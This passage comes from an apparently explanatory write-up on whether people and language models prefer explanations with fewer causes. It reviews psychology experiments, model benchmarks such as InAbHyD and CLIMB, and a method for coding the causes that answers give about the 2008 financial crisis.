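For social systems, people still judged a single cause more likely overall, even though they saw no advantage for one cause in the prior and an advantage for two in the fit. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this puzzle and suggest that the stated percentages may have discouraged people from using complexity as a guide to fit. The opposing rules explain why the preference for one cause shrinks, but in these studies it never reversed when people chose the most likely explanation.

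### How the causes combine

Another difference is that Treda had two symptoms to explain, whereas the question about China had one outcome, and each answer offered a reason for it. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo tested whether such differences matter. Each of their 544 adult participants compared a simple and a complex explanation within one of three causal structures. The ferry examples below are invented to illustrate these structures.

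| Structure | One cause | Two causes | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate effects | A storm made the ferry late and damaged its radio | An engine fault made it late and a power surge damaged its radio | Strongly for one cause |
| One effect that needs both causes | A storm made it late | The captain was ill and no replacement was free | Modestly for one cause |
| One effect that either cause could produce | A storm made it late | The engine failed and the dock gate jammed | For two causes |

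The reversal in the last row is odd in terms of probability. If an engine failure is enough to delay the ferry, adding a jammed gate doesn't explain the delay any better, and both happening together is less probable than either alone. Stating and matching the base rates and likelihoods weakened the preference for one cause in this study, and sometimes turned the preference for two causes back into a preference for one.

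The alien and China results may conflict because the questions were structured differently, which has little to do with whether the event is real. Lombrozo's task had the structure in the first row, while the China question was closer to the third. An evaluator who used only one of these structures could get either result, depending on which one they chose.

### Complex events and complex explanations

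Lim and Oppenheimer attribute the conflict to how complex the event is. Their complexity-matching hypothesis is that people want an explanation to be about as complex as whatever it explains. In one study, 286 people read about events such as a university's successful year, with either one or three pieces of supporting news. They then predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average prediction was 4.95 for one piece of news and 5.59 for three.

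Longer descriptions might have led people to expect longer explanations. A study of 253 people therefore kept the number of details at two and varied whether they were both good news, both bad news, or one of each. The average prediction was 5.67 when the details were mixed and 5.15 when they matched.

But the more complex explanations here mostly said more about the same cause, rather than naming more causes. When 201 people wrote their own explanations, raters judged those for the three-detail events to be more complex. These were also longer, at about 31 words against 26, but the number of causes hardly differed, at 1.29 for the three-detail events and 1.26 for the others.

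In another study, 523 people rated a sample of these explanations. Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for the three-detail events and 0.24 for the one-detail events. If people wanted an explanation's complexity to strictly match the event's, added complexity should have lowered satisfaction for the one-detail events. The evidence supports the weaker claim that people generally like elaboration, and like it more when the event seems complicated.

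### When an extra cause makes an explanation worse

In all these studies, people could have been unsure which causes were present. Konuk and colleagues removed that doubt by asking about a game whose rules and results participants knew completely. A player called John drew one ball from each of three boxes and needed at least two coloured balls to win. The chances of drawing a coloured ball were 5% for one box, 50% for another and 95% for the third, and all three balls he drew were coloured.

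The 356 participants rated statements such as "John won because he drew a coloured ball from box A", along with versions naming two or all three boxes. They generally rated explanations higher when they named more boxes, although any two coloured balls would have been enough to win. People who rated the pairs first rated the single-box explanations lower, perhaps because the pairs made the single causes look incomplete.

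The second experiment, with 311 people, used two boxes for purple balls and two for yellow. John won if he drew both purple balls or both yellow ones. In one round he drew both purple balls but only one yellow, and 260 people gave the purple pair the highest possible rating as an explanation of his win. Explanations that added the yellow ball, which had contributed nothing, scored lower. Even in a round where he drew all four balls, explanations naming three of them scored lower than the highest-rated pair among those three.

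Losses produced a different pattern. When John drew four white balls and lost, explanations that named three of them averaged 7.37 out of 9, and those that named two averaged 6.25. One white ball from each colour's boxes would have been enough to lose, so people again favoured an explanation with a redundant cause. Konuk and colleagues suspect that people picture losing as drawing no coloured balls at all, which would make every white ball seem to matter. If this holds for real events, people may want more causes for a failure than for a success, so a test should include both.

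Konuk and colleagues see a trade-off in these ratings. Citing an extra cause describes what happened more fully, but it can also wrongly suggest that the outcome depended on that cause.

### Does the longer answer win because it tells people more?

AB contains everything in A, so people may have preferred it because they learned more from it, without thinking it more probable. As with "the trees did it", AB could be more probable than A only if readers took A to mean that there were no other causes. Zemla and colleagues asked people whether the explanations were good, so the ratings can't show how people read A.

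Several results support the objection. AB was longer than A or B, and people rated it as more detailed. Participants may not have considered probability at all. One answer about China relied on a fall in the death rate, but the rate had risen slightly since the policy began, and the researchers suggest that people may have assumed the causes they read about were true. In the Reddit experiment, both length and the number of roots predicted quality. Once the researchers also accounted for how well written people thought each explanation was, length no longer predicted quality, and the evidence that the number of roots did was weaker (p = 0.08).

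Extra information can also raise ratings without adding causes, as it did in Lim and Oppenheimer's elaborated explanations. In *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, adding a full mechanism (an account of how the cause produces the effect) raised ratings of explanations by 2.07 points and ratings of causal claims by 1.37 points.

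Zemla and co-authors later ran five experiments, reported in *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations* (2023), in which people judged explanations differently depending on whether they included mechanisms. The researchers argue that people often judge competing explanations by how probable they are, but that when explanations include mechanisms, people also consider how well each one helps them understand what happened. An explanation with more causes can include more mechanisms and so can give a greater sense of understanding.

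Wanting more information can't explain everything, though. Mentioning the useless yellow ball made the explanation of John's game worse, even though it was a true fact. Liquin and Lombrozo found that stating probabilities could reverse a preference for two causes, which would be surprising if people only wanted to learn more. But wanting more information probably does explain much of AB's advantage, so Zemla's results are weak evidence that people think real events are more likely to have several causes.

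A test could separate the two explanations by varying length and the number of causes independently. For the 2003 blackout, an evaluator might write four answers:

- a short answer about the trees
- a longer answer about the trees, with more detail on how they disabled the lines
- a short answer about the trees and the unaware operators
- a longer answer about the trees and the unaware operators

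Comparing the two short answers with each other, and the two longer ones with each other, shows the effect of adding a cause at the same length. Comparing the two answers about the trees shows the effect of detail alone. One group should rate how good each answer is, and another how probable it is. The second group will need to be told whether "the trees" rules out the operators.

### Choosing a human baseline

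The finding that people prefer simple explanations is therefore not a valid baseline for real events. Suppose a model rates the one-cause answer about the blackout at 5.0 out of 7 and the two-cause answer at 5.3. Compared with Lombrozo's students, 71% of whom chose a single disease to explain an alien's symptoms, the model would seem to favour complex explanations unusually strongly. But if people who read the same two answers about the blackout rated them 4.6 and 5.6, the model's preference for the two-cause answer would actually be 0.7 points weaker than theirs.

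A comparison between people and a model should use the same items, question and response format for both. People who rated answers about real events liked several causes, while people who wrote explanations for Lim and Oppenheimer gave fewer than 1.3 causes on average, in about 30 words. The people and events differed, but the gap is large enough to make comparing a model's written answers with human ratings unreliable. People and the model should also have the same length limit, because a 300-word answer is hard to compare with a 30-word one.

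The order effect found by Konuk and colleagues is a reason to control which answers each respondent has already seen. If each person rates only one answer but the model is given all of them in one conversation, the model may rate the single-cause answer lower only because a fuller one came just before it.

The evaluator should compare the ratings item by item before averaging them. AB was rated clearly higher than the better of its two parts on only three of Zemla's six questions, so an average could hide that a model agreed with people on some events and disagreed on others. The choice of participants also matters. Zemla's participants all lived in the United States, and demographers might have rated the answers about China quite differently.

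A model's ratings can match people's and still be wrong. For example, a model would agree with the human baseline if it gave a high rating to the answer with the false claim about China's death rate.

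## Testing models on cases where the right number of causes is known

An evaluator also needs cases where the causes are known. Researchers have invented such cases, with mixed results. In logic puzzles with hidden facts to recover, models often gave more hypotheses than they needed. When asked for probabilities in a small invented system with two causes, most recent models discounted one cause more strongly than people did after learning about the other. When diagnosing simulated patients with up to four diseases, models often missed a disease, but they also named diseases that the patient didn't have.

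### Puzzles with a shortest answer

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave models puzzles about invented categories. In one of the easier puzzles, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, and Jerry is a dalpist of no stated kind. All three are rainy. The model must propose hypotheses to explain this, and the intended answer is that dalpists are rainy.

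InAbHyD is a collection of more than 2,000 puzzles. A program generates each one by building a tree of categories and hiding some of its facts. Taller trees make harder puzzles. The model sees the remaining facts and some observations that the hidden facts would explain. A hidden fact might be a property of a category (dalpists are rainy), a link between two categories (rompuses are dalpists) or an individual's membership of a category (Jerry is a dalpist).

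Sun and Saparov scored the answers in three ways, including weak and strong accuracy. Weak accuracy is the share of answers that explain every observation. Strong accuracy is the share that exactly match the hidden facts, which are always the shortest complete explanation. The answer "rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy" would count towards weak accuracy but not strong accuracy.

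The third score, quality, gives partial credit to answers that explain everything but are longer than necessary. It is the average number of times the explanations of the observations use each hypothesis in the answer, divided by the same average for the hidden facts. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0. Sun and Saparov illustrate the calculation with real animals, and the table shows how many times the explanations use each hypothesis.

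| Hypothesis | Hidden facts | A longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fae is a tiger | 3 | 3 |
| All mammals are hairy | 3 | 3 |
| All rodents are mammals | 3 | not given |
| All rats are mammals | not given | 2 |
| All squirrels are mammals | not given | 1 |
| All cats are hairy | not given | 1 |
| Total uses ÷ number of hypotheses | 9 ÷ 3 = 3 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 |

The longer answer's quality is 10/5 divided by 9/3, or 0.67. By the same method, the three-part answer about the rainy dalpists would score 0.33, because each of its hypotheses explains one observation while the intended answer explains all three.

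The test covered seven models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, o3 and GPT-4o, and four models from Meta, Google and DeepSeek whose weights anyone can download. With one hidden fact and a one-level tree, all the models scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. They did much worse with several hidden facts. When the tree grew from one level to two, the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5, but accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for nearly every model tested without worked examples or special prompting. On four-level trees, with an average of 20 observations and 6.6 hidden facts, models still explained everything at least 20% of the time but hardly ever found the shortest answer.

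GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Meta's older Llama 3 model when all three had prompts that encouraged reasoning. Weak accuracy was often close to perfect on small trees, but strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew.

Sun and Saparov read 200 answers and then had GPT-4o sort the errors into four types. Unnecessary hypotheses were the most common type at every tree height. One model, told that dropants are a kind of gomper, answered that every gomper is rainy and that every dropant is rainy. The other types were reversing a relationship (all mammals are cats), offering an observation as its own explanation, and mentioning things that weren't in the puzzle.

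### Did the models want longer answers?

These results may not show any preference, even though they look like the opposite of a simplicity preference. The example prompts that Sun and Saparov print require hypotheses that explain all the observations, but don't require as few as possible, so a model can add an unnecessary hypothesis and still follow the instructions.

It's also possible that the models would have given the shortest answer if they had found it, as they usually did in the easiest puzzles. Eight solved examples from trees of the same height improved strong accuracy on three- and four-level trees. Examples from one-level trees made little difference, even though they would also have shown the models that the researchers wanted short answers. This suggests that the difficulty of the search was a large part of the problem.

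A taller tree is harder to search and also offers more ways to give a needlessly long answer, so tree height doesn't settle the question. An evaluator could learn more by showing the model both answers to the dalpist puzzle and asking which is better. A model that hadn't come up with "dalpists are rainy" but chose it when shown both would have a search problem, while one that chose the longer list would prefer the longer answer.

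That preference might even be reasonable. If dalpists are rainy, then rompuses, sarpers and Jerry must all be rainy, but the reverse doesn't follow, since nobody has observed a gergit. The longer list is therefore at least as probable as the general rule, unless it is taken to mean that gergits are not rainy. The same ambiguity arises with the 2003 blackout, since "the trees did it" may or may not be meant to rule out other causes.

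Sun and Saparov justify their quality score by assuming a prior under which explanations with fewer assumptions are always more probable. The puzzles can therefore test whether a model finds the shortest explanation, but not whether that explanation should be believed. To check the score against human judgment, the researchers had three judges pick the best of three answers to each of 100 puzzles, and the score matched the majority choice 79% of the time. But the judges had been told to choose the most concise answer that explained the observations, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer concise answers unprompted.

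The puzzles would also be a poor way to detect a simplicity bias, because any answer shorter than the hidden facts must leave something unexplained and so scores 0, just as a nonsensical answer does. To find the bias, a researcher would need to count how many of the failed answers were too short.

### Two possible causes of one effect

People often doubt one possible cause of an event after discovering another, and up to a point they're right to. Learning that one cause was present can make another possible cause of the same effect less probable, which is called explaining away.

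Suppose fog and staff shortages are the only things that make a ferry late. Each happens on 30% of days, independently of the other, and each delays the ferry 80% of the time. Over 10,000 days, we would expect this:

| Fog | Staff shortage | Days | Chance of a late ferry | Days with a late ferry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 900 | 96% | 864 |
| Yes | No | 2,100 | 80% | 1,680 |
| No | Yes | 2,100 | 80% | 1,680 |
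| No | No | 4,900 | 0% | 0 |

The ferry is late on 4,224 days, and 2,544 of those are foggy, so if we know only that the ferry is late, the probability of fog is 0.60. If we also learn that there is a staff shortage, the probability falls to 0.34, because 864 of the 2,544 late days with a shortage are foggy.

The probability of fog falls, but it stays slightly above the 0.30 that applies on an ordinary day. One time in five, a shortage doesn't delay the ferry, so the delay is still slight evidence of fog. If a shortage always caused a delay, the probability of fog would fall to exactly 0.30.

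Someone with a simplicity bias might think that the shortage explains the delay, so there probably wasn't any fog, and put the probability of fog at 0.05. Someone who left it at 0.60 would make the opposite mistake. If we learned that there was no shortage, the probability of fog would rise to 1, because nothing else could have delayed the ferry.

### What people and models do with two causes

In a study published in 2017 by the psychologists Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann, 48 undergraduates reasoned about causes and effects. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The students estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely one of the three was, given what they knew about the others. They didn't learn how common the causes were or how reliably they worked, so no particular number was correct. The researchers could only check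 whether the estimates moved in the right direction and were consistent with each other.

Dettki, Lake and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), put the same questions to four models. They looked for two changes, which in the ferry example are the fall from 0.60 to 0.34 when the other cause is present and the rise from 0.60 to 1 when it is absent. People made both changes, but they were small. No model clearly made both:

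- Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its estimate when the other cause was present, but raised it by less than 2 points when the other cause was absent.
- GPT-4o raised its estimate a lot when the other cause was absent, but lowered it only slightly when the other cause was present.
- Claude 3 Opus also raised its estimate a lot when the other cause was absent, but moved in the wrong direction when the other cause was present.
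- GPT-3.5 moved in the wrong direction when the other cause was present and barely moved when it was absent.

The picture changed with newer models. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested more than 20 and measured explaining away with a single number:

explaining away = P(cause 1, given the effect and no cause 2) − P(cause 1, given the effect and cause 2)

For the ferry, this is 1 − 0.34, or 0.66. People scored about 0.1, and most models scored much higher. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt lowered many models' scores, but asking the models to reason step by step largely restored their scores.

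This number combines the two changes that the 2025 study measured separately. Of the ferry's 0.66, only 0.26 comes from learning that the other cause was present, and the remaining 0.40 comes from learning that it was absent. A model could score 0.40 without lowering the probability it assigns to one cause when another is found, so an evaluator interested in simplicity should report the two parts separately.

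A low score doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake either. Suppose someone thinks that fog and staff shortages each delay the ferry only half the time they occur, and that unmentioned causes would delay it on 30% of days anyway. If each named cause still happens on 30% of days, the correct probability of fog when the ferry is delayed is 0.48 if there was no shortage and 0.35 if there was. Someone who reasoned correctly from these beliefs would therefore score 0.13, close to the human result.

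Dettki and colleagues found signs that people do think this way. They estimated how strong each respondent took the stated causes to be, then subtracted how likely the respondent thought the effect was without them. Most models scored higher than people on this measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to the maximum of 1, which means it treated the stated causes as sufficient and as the only ones. The prompts didn't say whether to allow for other causes, so both interpretations were fair.

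That difference may matter more for real events than explaining away does. If a user asks whether bad management or bad luck caused a blackout, a model that treats those as the only possible causes will leave out any others, however well it weighs the two. The study didn't test questions like this, so it's unclear whether models would do the same when answering them.

Even with no information about the effect, people thought one cause was more likely if the other was present. This was a mistake because the causes were supposed to be independent, and allowing for other causes doesn't justify it. GPT-3.5 did this even more strongly than people, but most of the newer models didn't do it. The 2025 study describes a model of human reasoning in which this tendency to expect causes to occur together also weakens explaining away. People's low scores could therefore be partly due to this mistake and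 partly due to a reasonable allowance for things the story left out.

None of this shows that the models have a simplicity bias. Their strong explaining away could be exactly right, given what they assume about the causes. But an evaluator could check for a bias without knowing any base rates, by asking a model two questions:

- How likely is fog, given that there was a staff shortage?
- How likely is fog, given that there was a staff shortage and the ferry was late?

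The second answer should never be lower than the first, as long as fog can't make the ferry more punctual. In the example, the correct answers are 0.30 and 0.34. A model that gave 0.30 and then 0.10 would be treating the shortage as evidence that there was no fog, which is too much explaining away. Both studies included questions of these two kinds, so researchers could run this check on existing answers.

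### Patients with more than one disease

The two-cause questions list the causes to consider and state what has happened. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gave models the harder job of interviewing a simulated patient and working out everything that was wrong. The benchmark has 1,600 patients, half built from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic medical records, and half from ePOCT+, a set of rules for diagnosing sick children. Equal numbers have one, two, three and four diseases.

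To simulate a patient with two diseases, a program picks two that can occur together and merges their findings. It keeps the patient only if each disease has at least one finding the other lacks. It then adds one or two unrelated complaints, since real patients have those too.

The model playing the doctor gets the patient's age, sex and opening complaint, along with a list of possible diseases. It can ask up to 20 questions, which a second model answers from the patient's record. The doctor model's instructions include a warning that the patient may have more than one disease and the sentence "Do not stop investigating after finding one likely diagnosis". In another version of the test, the doctor model gets the whole record at once, so it doesn't need to ask questions.

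The strictest score is the share of patients for whom the model's answer is exactly the right set of diseases. The Jaccard score gives partial credit. It is the number of correct diseases in the model's answer divided by the number of diseases in either the true set or the answer. If a patient has influenza and an ear infection and the model's answer is influenza and bronchitis, the Jaccard score is 1/3, because the two sets contain three different diseases and share one.

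| Model | DDXPlus, interview | DDXPlus, full record | ePOCT+, interview | ePOCT+, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 8% | 11% | 8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8% | 26% | 10% | 21% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 6% | 17% | 6% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2% | 11% | 5% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 4% | 6% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 | 1% | 10% | 7% | 20% |

A model's exact score is the share of patients for whom it named exactly the right set of diseases. On DDXPlus, GPT-5.6's exact score fell from 27% for patients with one disease to 6% for those with two, and to zero for those with three or four. Its partial credit in the interviews averaged about 0.3.

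The full DDXPlus records usually contained enough information for a correct diagnosis. A simple statistical classifier that read them got the exact set of diseases for 91% of patients with two diseases, compared with 10% for GPT-5.6. The classifier had an advantage over GPT-5.6 because it had trained on about 80,000 patients from the same program and so had learned how that program builds them.

### Why the second disease gets lost

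Kesmen and colleagues ran a series of experiments on GPT-5.6 to find the reason. They considered three habits that could make a doctor miss a second disease.

The first is anchoring, or sticking with the first idea. In one experiment, every patient had two equally severe diseases, and the researchers ran each interview twice, starting once with findings from each disease. GPT-5.6 identified the disease whose findings came first about twice as often as the other one. Its most common final answer included the first disease and left out the other. Each disease came first in one of the two interviews, so the difference can't be because one was easier to recognise.

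Hinting at the second disease in the opening helped somewhat. In a related experiment, the opening mentioned two more symptoms, which belonged either to the first disease alone or to both diseases. GPT-5.6 named the second disease for 37% of patients when the symptoms belonged only to the first, and for 51% when they belonged to both. But it named both diseases for only slightly more patients, 32% compared with 27%.

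The second habit, stopping the search once one disease has turned up, explains less than the first. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 keep asking questions after it was ready to give a diagnosis, most of the diseases it added were wrong. After 20 questions, it had correctly identified an average of 1.3 diseases in patients with two and 1.9 in patients with four.

The third habit is treating diseases as mutually exclusive, so that evidence for one counts against the other. This would be explaining away taken too far, as if hearing about the staff shortage reduced the probability of fog to zero. Kesmen and colleagues point out that this habit could produce the other two, but it doesn't fit all the results neatly. When shared symptoms made GPT-5.6 more likely to name the second disease, it named the first about as often as before. If it had treated the two as competing, it should have named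 the first less often.

The model also had trouble with the evidence itself. The researchers built another 336 patients from seven respiratory diseases, half with one disease and half with two. They matched each two-disease patient to a one-disease patient with the same opening. This time the doctor chose its questions from a fixed menu. GPT-5.6 used all 20 questions in 334 of the 336 interviews, so early stopping can't explain its mistakes here. It found the exact pair for only 17% of the patients with two diseases. A decision tree trained on similar patients got 82% using the same menu and about eight questions.

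Part of the problem was that, for the same number of questions, each of GPT-5.6's questions about a two-disease patient yielded roughly half as much information as one of the tree's. It also tended to ask both patients in a pair much the same questions, even when the second disease had changed the answers. But having the full record didn't fix the problem, because GPT-5.6 still found exactly the right two diseases only 26% of the time.

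### Missed causes and invented ones

The number of diseases that GPT-5.6 named doesn't support reading these results as a simplicity bias, even though sticking with a first idea and missing the second disease looks like a preference for a single explanation. The next table gives averages per patient, calculated from the error rates that Kesmen and colleagues report for the respiratory patients.

| Evidence | True diseases | Missed | Wrongly added | Total named |
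|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's own interview | 1 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| GPT-5.6's own interview | 2 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1.94 |
| Full record | 1 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1.47 |
| Full record | 2 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 2.33 |

For patients with two diseases, GPT-5.6 named almost exactly two on average after an interview, and more than two when it had the full record. For patients with one disease, it named too many in both settings. It usually named about the right number of diseases, but often the wrong ones. When it named exactly two for a patient who had two, both were correct only 29% of the time.

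The averages don't show that some answers named too few diseases. After its interviews, GPT-5.6 named only one disease for 24% of the patients who had two, and three or more for another 16%. With the full record, the first share fell to 10% and the second rose to 38%.

GPT-5.6 also didn't adjust its answers enough. The second disease raised the average number of diseases it named by only 0.49 after an interview, compared with 0.86 when it had the full record. In the forced choices between one alien disease and two, this would look more like a shallow slope, where answers respond weakly to the evidence, than a lean towards one cause.

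The instructions may have strongly affected these numbers. The researchers told GPT-5.6 that the patient might have several diseases and warned it not to stop at one, which could easily have led it to add diseases that weren't there. With neutral instructions, it might have named fewer. The researchers also ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, partly to save money. They cite evidence that reasoning models lose as much accuracy as others in long conversations, but this doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 would read a full record if it could reason first.

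### What each test could show about a simplicity bias

The tests differ in what a simplicity bias would look like and in how easily something else could hide or imitate it.

| Test | What a simplicity bias would look like | What could hide or imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| InAbHyD puzzles | Answers too short to explain all the observations | Every incomplete answer scores 0, whatever is wrong with it |
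| Judgments about two causes | The probability of one cause falling below its usual level once another is known | The respondent's assumptions about causes that nobody mentioned |
| CLIMB patients | More diseases missed than wrongly added | Instructions that encourage the model to look for more diseases |

In the puzzles and the patient cases, the model has to come up with the causes itself, which is closer to ordinary explanation than a forced choice is but makes failures harder to interpret. A model that misses a second disease may prefer one-disease explanations, or it may not have thought of the right second disease. The two-cause judgments avoid this problem because both causes are given in the question, but that means they can't show whether the model would have thought of either one.

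Puzzles about categories are also less like real causal questions than the other tests are. "All mammals are hairy" is a general rule, and finding the fewest rules that fit a set of facts is different from deciding how many causes a particular event had. The closest are those where an individual's membership of one category explains several of its properties, as one disease explains several symptoms. Models did better on these than on the other category puzzles.

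A few changes could make CLIMB a more direct test. The evaluator would tell the model how often patients have one disease or two, and remove the warning about stopping too soon. As in the loom test, the model would be allowed to reason in only some runs, and some patients would have only one disease.

Suppose a model then named an average of 1.0 diseases for patients with one and 1.4 for patients with two, and that for the second group it missed 0.7 and wrongly added 0.1. That would be much better evidence of a simplicity bias than anything in the GPT-5.6 results. The evaluator could then show the model the full record and ask it to choose between the true pair and the best single disease. If it chose the pair, the bias would lie in generating explanations, not in judging them. If it chose the single disease even though the record made the pair far more probable, it would be making the same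 mistake as the students who chose one alien disease when the odds were against it.

Anchoring needs a separate test, because a model that settles on the first cause it reads about and ignores the rest can seem to have a simplicity bias. Evaluators can easily test for this by changing the order of the evidence. For the 2003 blackout, they could give a model the same records twice, starting once with the tree contacts and once with the operators who didn't realise their system was failing. A model with a simplicity bias might blame only the trees both times, while an anchored model would be more likely to blame the trees the first time and the operators the second.

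## Measuring how many causes a written answer gives

In CLIMB, a program chose each patient's diseases, so the researchers knew the right answer. Nobody has a definitive list of the causes of the 2008 financial crisis. To measure how many of them a model gives, an evaluator has to compile a reference list from expert sources and compare the model's answers with it.

### From an event to a set of coded answers

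The evaluator should choose events that several experts have explained independently. The set should include contested and settled events, and a few with one dominant cause. Otherwise, a model that gave six causes for every event would look well informed.

The next step is to compile the reference list of causes, which depends heavily on the sources chosen. The official inquiry into the 2008 crisis, by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), could not agree on a list. In the FCIC's *Conclusions*, the majority blamed failures in regulation, corporate governance, borrowing, government preparedness and ethics. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, three dissenting members, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, listed ten essential causes. A fourth dissenter, Wallison, argued that the crisis would not have happened without US government housing policy.

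A survey of economists provides a ready-made list of causes. Panels in the United States and Europe rated the importance of 12 factors from 0 to 5 for the Initiative on Global Markets' *Factors Contributing to the 2008 Global Financial Crisis* (2017). According to Chicago Booth's *What Contributed Most to the Financial Crisis?*, the average ratings ranged from 4.37 for flawed financial regulation and supervision to 1.36 for fair-value accounting, which makes banks value assets at current market prices. Government support for mortgages and home ownership came ninth. An answer that blamed only housing policy would cover one of the 12 factors on this list but everything on a list taken from Wallison.

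The panellists' comments show that even this list needs work. Marco Pagano wrote that several items were facets of the same phenomenon. Christian Leuz considered the runs on short-term bank funding a mechanism rather than a cause. Richard Portes wanted to add excessive borrowing throughout the financial system and the refusal to lend to Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt. The economist Arnold Kling noted in *Complexity illustrated by the financial crisis* that "flawed regulation" could mean the repeal of the law separating commercial from investment banking or the international rules on bank capital. The evaluator needs to settle such matters in writing before reading any model's answers.

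Then the evaluator collects the answers, asking each question many times in new conversations and recording the model version and settings.

The people who label the answers, called coders, next split each answer into causal claims. *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text* (Hagen, Deckers and colleagues, 2025) describes three conditions that help decide whether a statement is causal. The effect can't come before the cause, it must be less likely without the cause, and it can only rarely bring about the cause. Coders can also try rephrasing the statement as "A causes B". "House prices had doubled" can't be rephrased this way as it stands, because it names no effect.

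Published instructions for extracting causes may need changes to work on other kinds of writing. The prompt in *EconCausal* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, sensibly excludes correlations and descriptive statistics. But it also excludes theoretical conjectures and prioritises claims backed by particular statistical methods. Those two rules suit economics papers, but they could discard much of an ordinary answer about history.

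Coders should label each claim as asserted, denied or attributed to somebody else. Hagen and colleagues found that extraction models trained without examples of denials tended to label "A does not cause B" as "A causes B". A careful answer about the 2008 financial crisis might well contain denials. The three dissenters, for example, wrote that the Community Reinvestment Act, which encouraged banks to lend in poorer areas, was not a significant cause.

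Merging duplicates is hard. Fact-checkers already use language models to split text into single claims, and the claims they produce rarely misstate it. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found only one that got the original wrong. But *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that different splitters can divide the same text into different numbers of claims. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), human judges found that a splitter called FActScore captured nearly everything in a text but scored close to zero for uniqueness, so treating each of its claims as a separate cause would count many causes more than once.

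Comparing words won't reliably find the duplicates. *CREDENCE* (2026) notes that a common measure of word overlap doesn't count "X is large" and "X is big" as a match. Automated methods can also make the opposite mistake. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) tried using code to tidy the names of causes, but it tended to merge different ones, such as GDP and GNP. Using a fixed list of causes reduces both problems. *Causal Claims in Economics* (2025) maps the claims in economics papers onto standard concepts, and an evaluator can map answers onto the reference list in the same way, keeping unmatched causes separate.

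Finally, two people should code a sample independently. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agreed on 90% of claims and would have agreed on 60% by chance alone, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or 0.75. Hagen and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.74 for their annotations of news text.

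Models can help find the passages that most need human attention. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed 93% of the time on texts that models had labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. People should still check a random sample, because several models could share a mistake. When a person and a model disagree, an independent expert can judge the two codings without knowing which came from the model, a method used in *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026).

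### Five measures

The coded answers give five scores.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Distinct causes | Count the causes the answer asserts, after merging duplicates |
| Unexplained causes | Count the distinct causes that the answer doesn't trace to another cause |
| Coverage | Divide the number of reference causes the answer asserts by the length of the reference list |
| Expert support | Divide the number of distinct causes that experts support by the number of distinct causes |
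| Effective number of causes | Divide 1 by the sum of the squared weights |

The first two measures correspond to node simplicity and root simplicity. The last is useful because an answer can name four causes and still put nearly all the blame on one.

To calculate the effective number of causes, coders weight each cause by its importance in the answer, so that the weights add up to 1. They then divide 1 by the sum of the squared weights. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1 ÷ (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 1.9 effective causes. Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1 ÷ 0.30, or 3.3. If all the weights are equal, the result is the number of causes. Economists use the same sum of squares, calculated from firms' market shares and known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

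The economists' ratings show how widely two experts can differ. Dividing each rating by the panellist's total gives rough weights. Olivier Blanchard rated every factor at least 1 and six of them 4 or 5, which gives 10.1 effective causes. Nicholas Bloom gave 5 to inflated beliefs about house prices, 3 to bad incentives and fraud in mortgages, and 1 or 0 to the other ten factors, which gives 3.8. A model that put most of the blame on house prices would give a simpler account than Blanchard's, but not necessarily simpler than Bloom's.

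These weights measure how much an answer emphasises each cause, not how much each cause contributed. Thomas (2011), in *Testimony before the House Committee on Financial Services*, described the dissenters' ten causes as individually necessary and together sufficient. If he was right, removing any one of them would have prevented the crisis, so it would make little sense to call one responsible for 40% of it.

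### Scoring an answer about the 2008 crisis

Here is an invented answer of the kind a model might give:

> The main cause was a housing bubble, because buyers and lenders assumed that house prices would keep rising. Savings from China and the oil exporters had made borrowing cheap, which fed the bubble. Rating agencies gave top marks to risky mortgage securities, so investors underestimated the danger and believed the securities were safe. When house prices fell, lenders who had been funding the banks overnight refused to renew their loans. Computerised trading also played a part. The Community Reinvestment Act did not cause the crisis.

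A splitter might find eight claims in this. "Underestimated the danger" and "believed the securities were safe" are the same cause, and the last sentence is a denial, so six distinct causes remain. They fit together like this:

```
foreign savings ──> house-price beliefs ──> loss of overnight funding ──┐
rating failures ──> underestimated risk ────────────────────────────────┼─> crisis
computerised trading ───────────────────────────────────────────────────┘
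```

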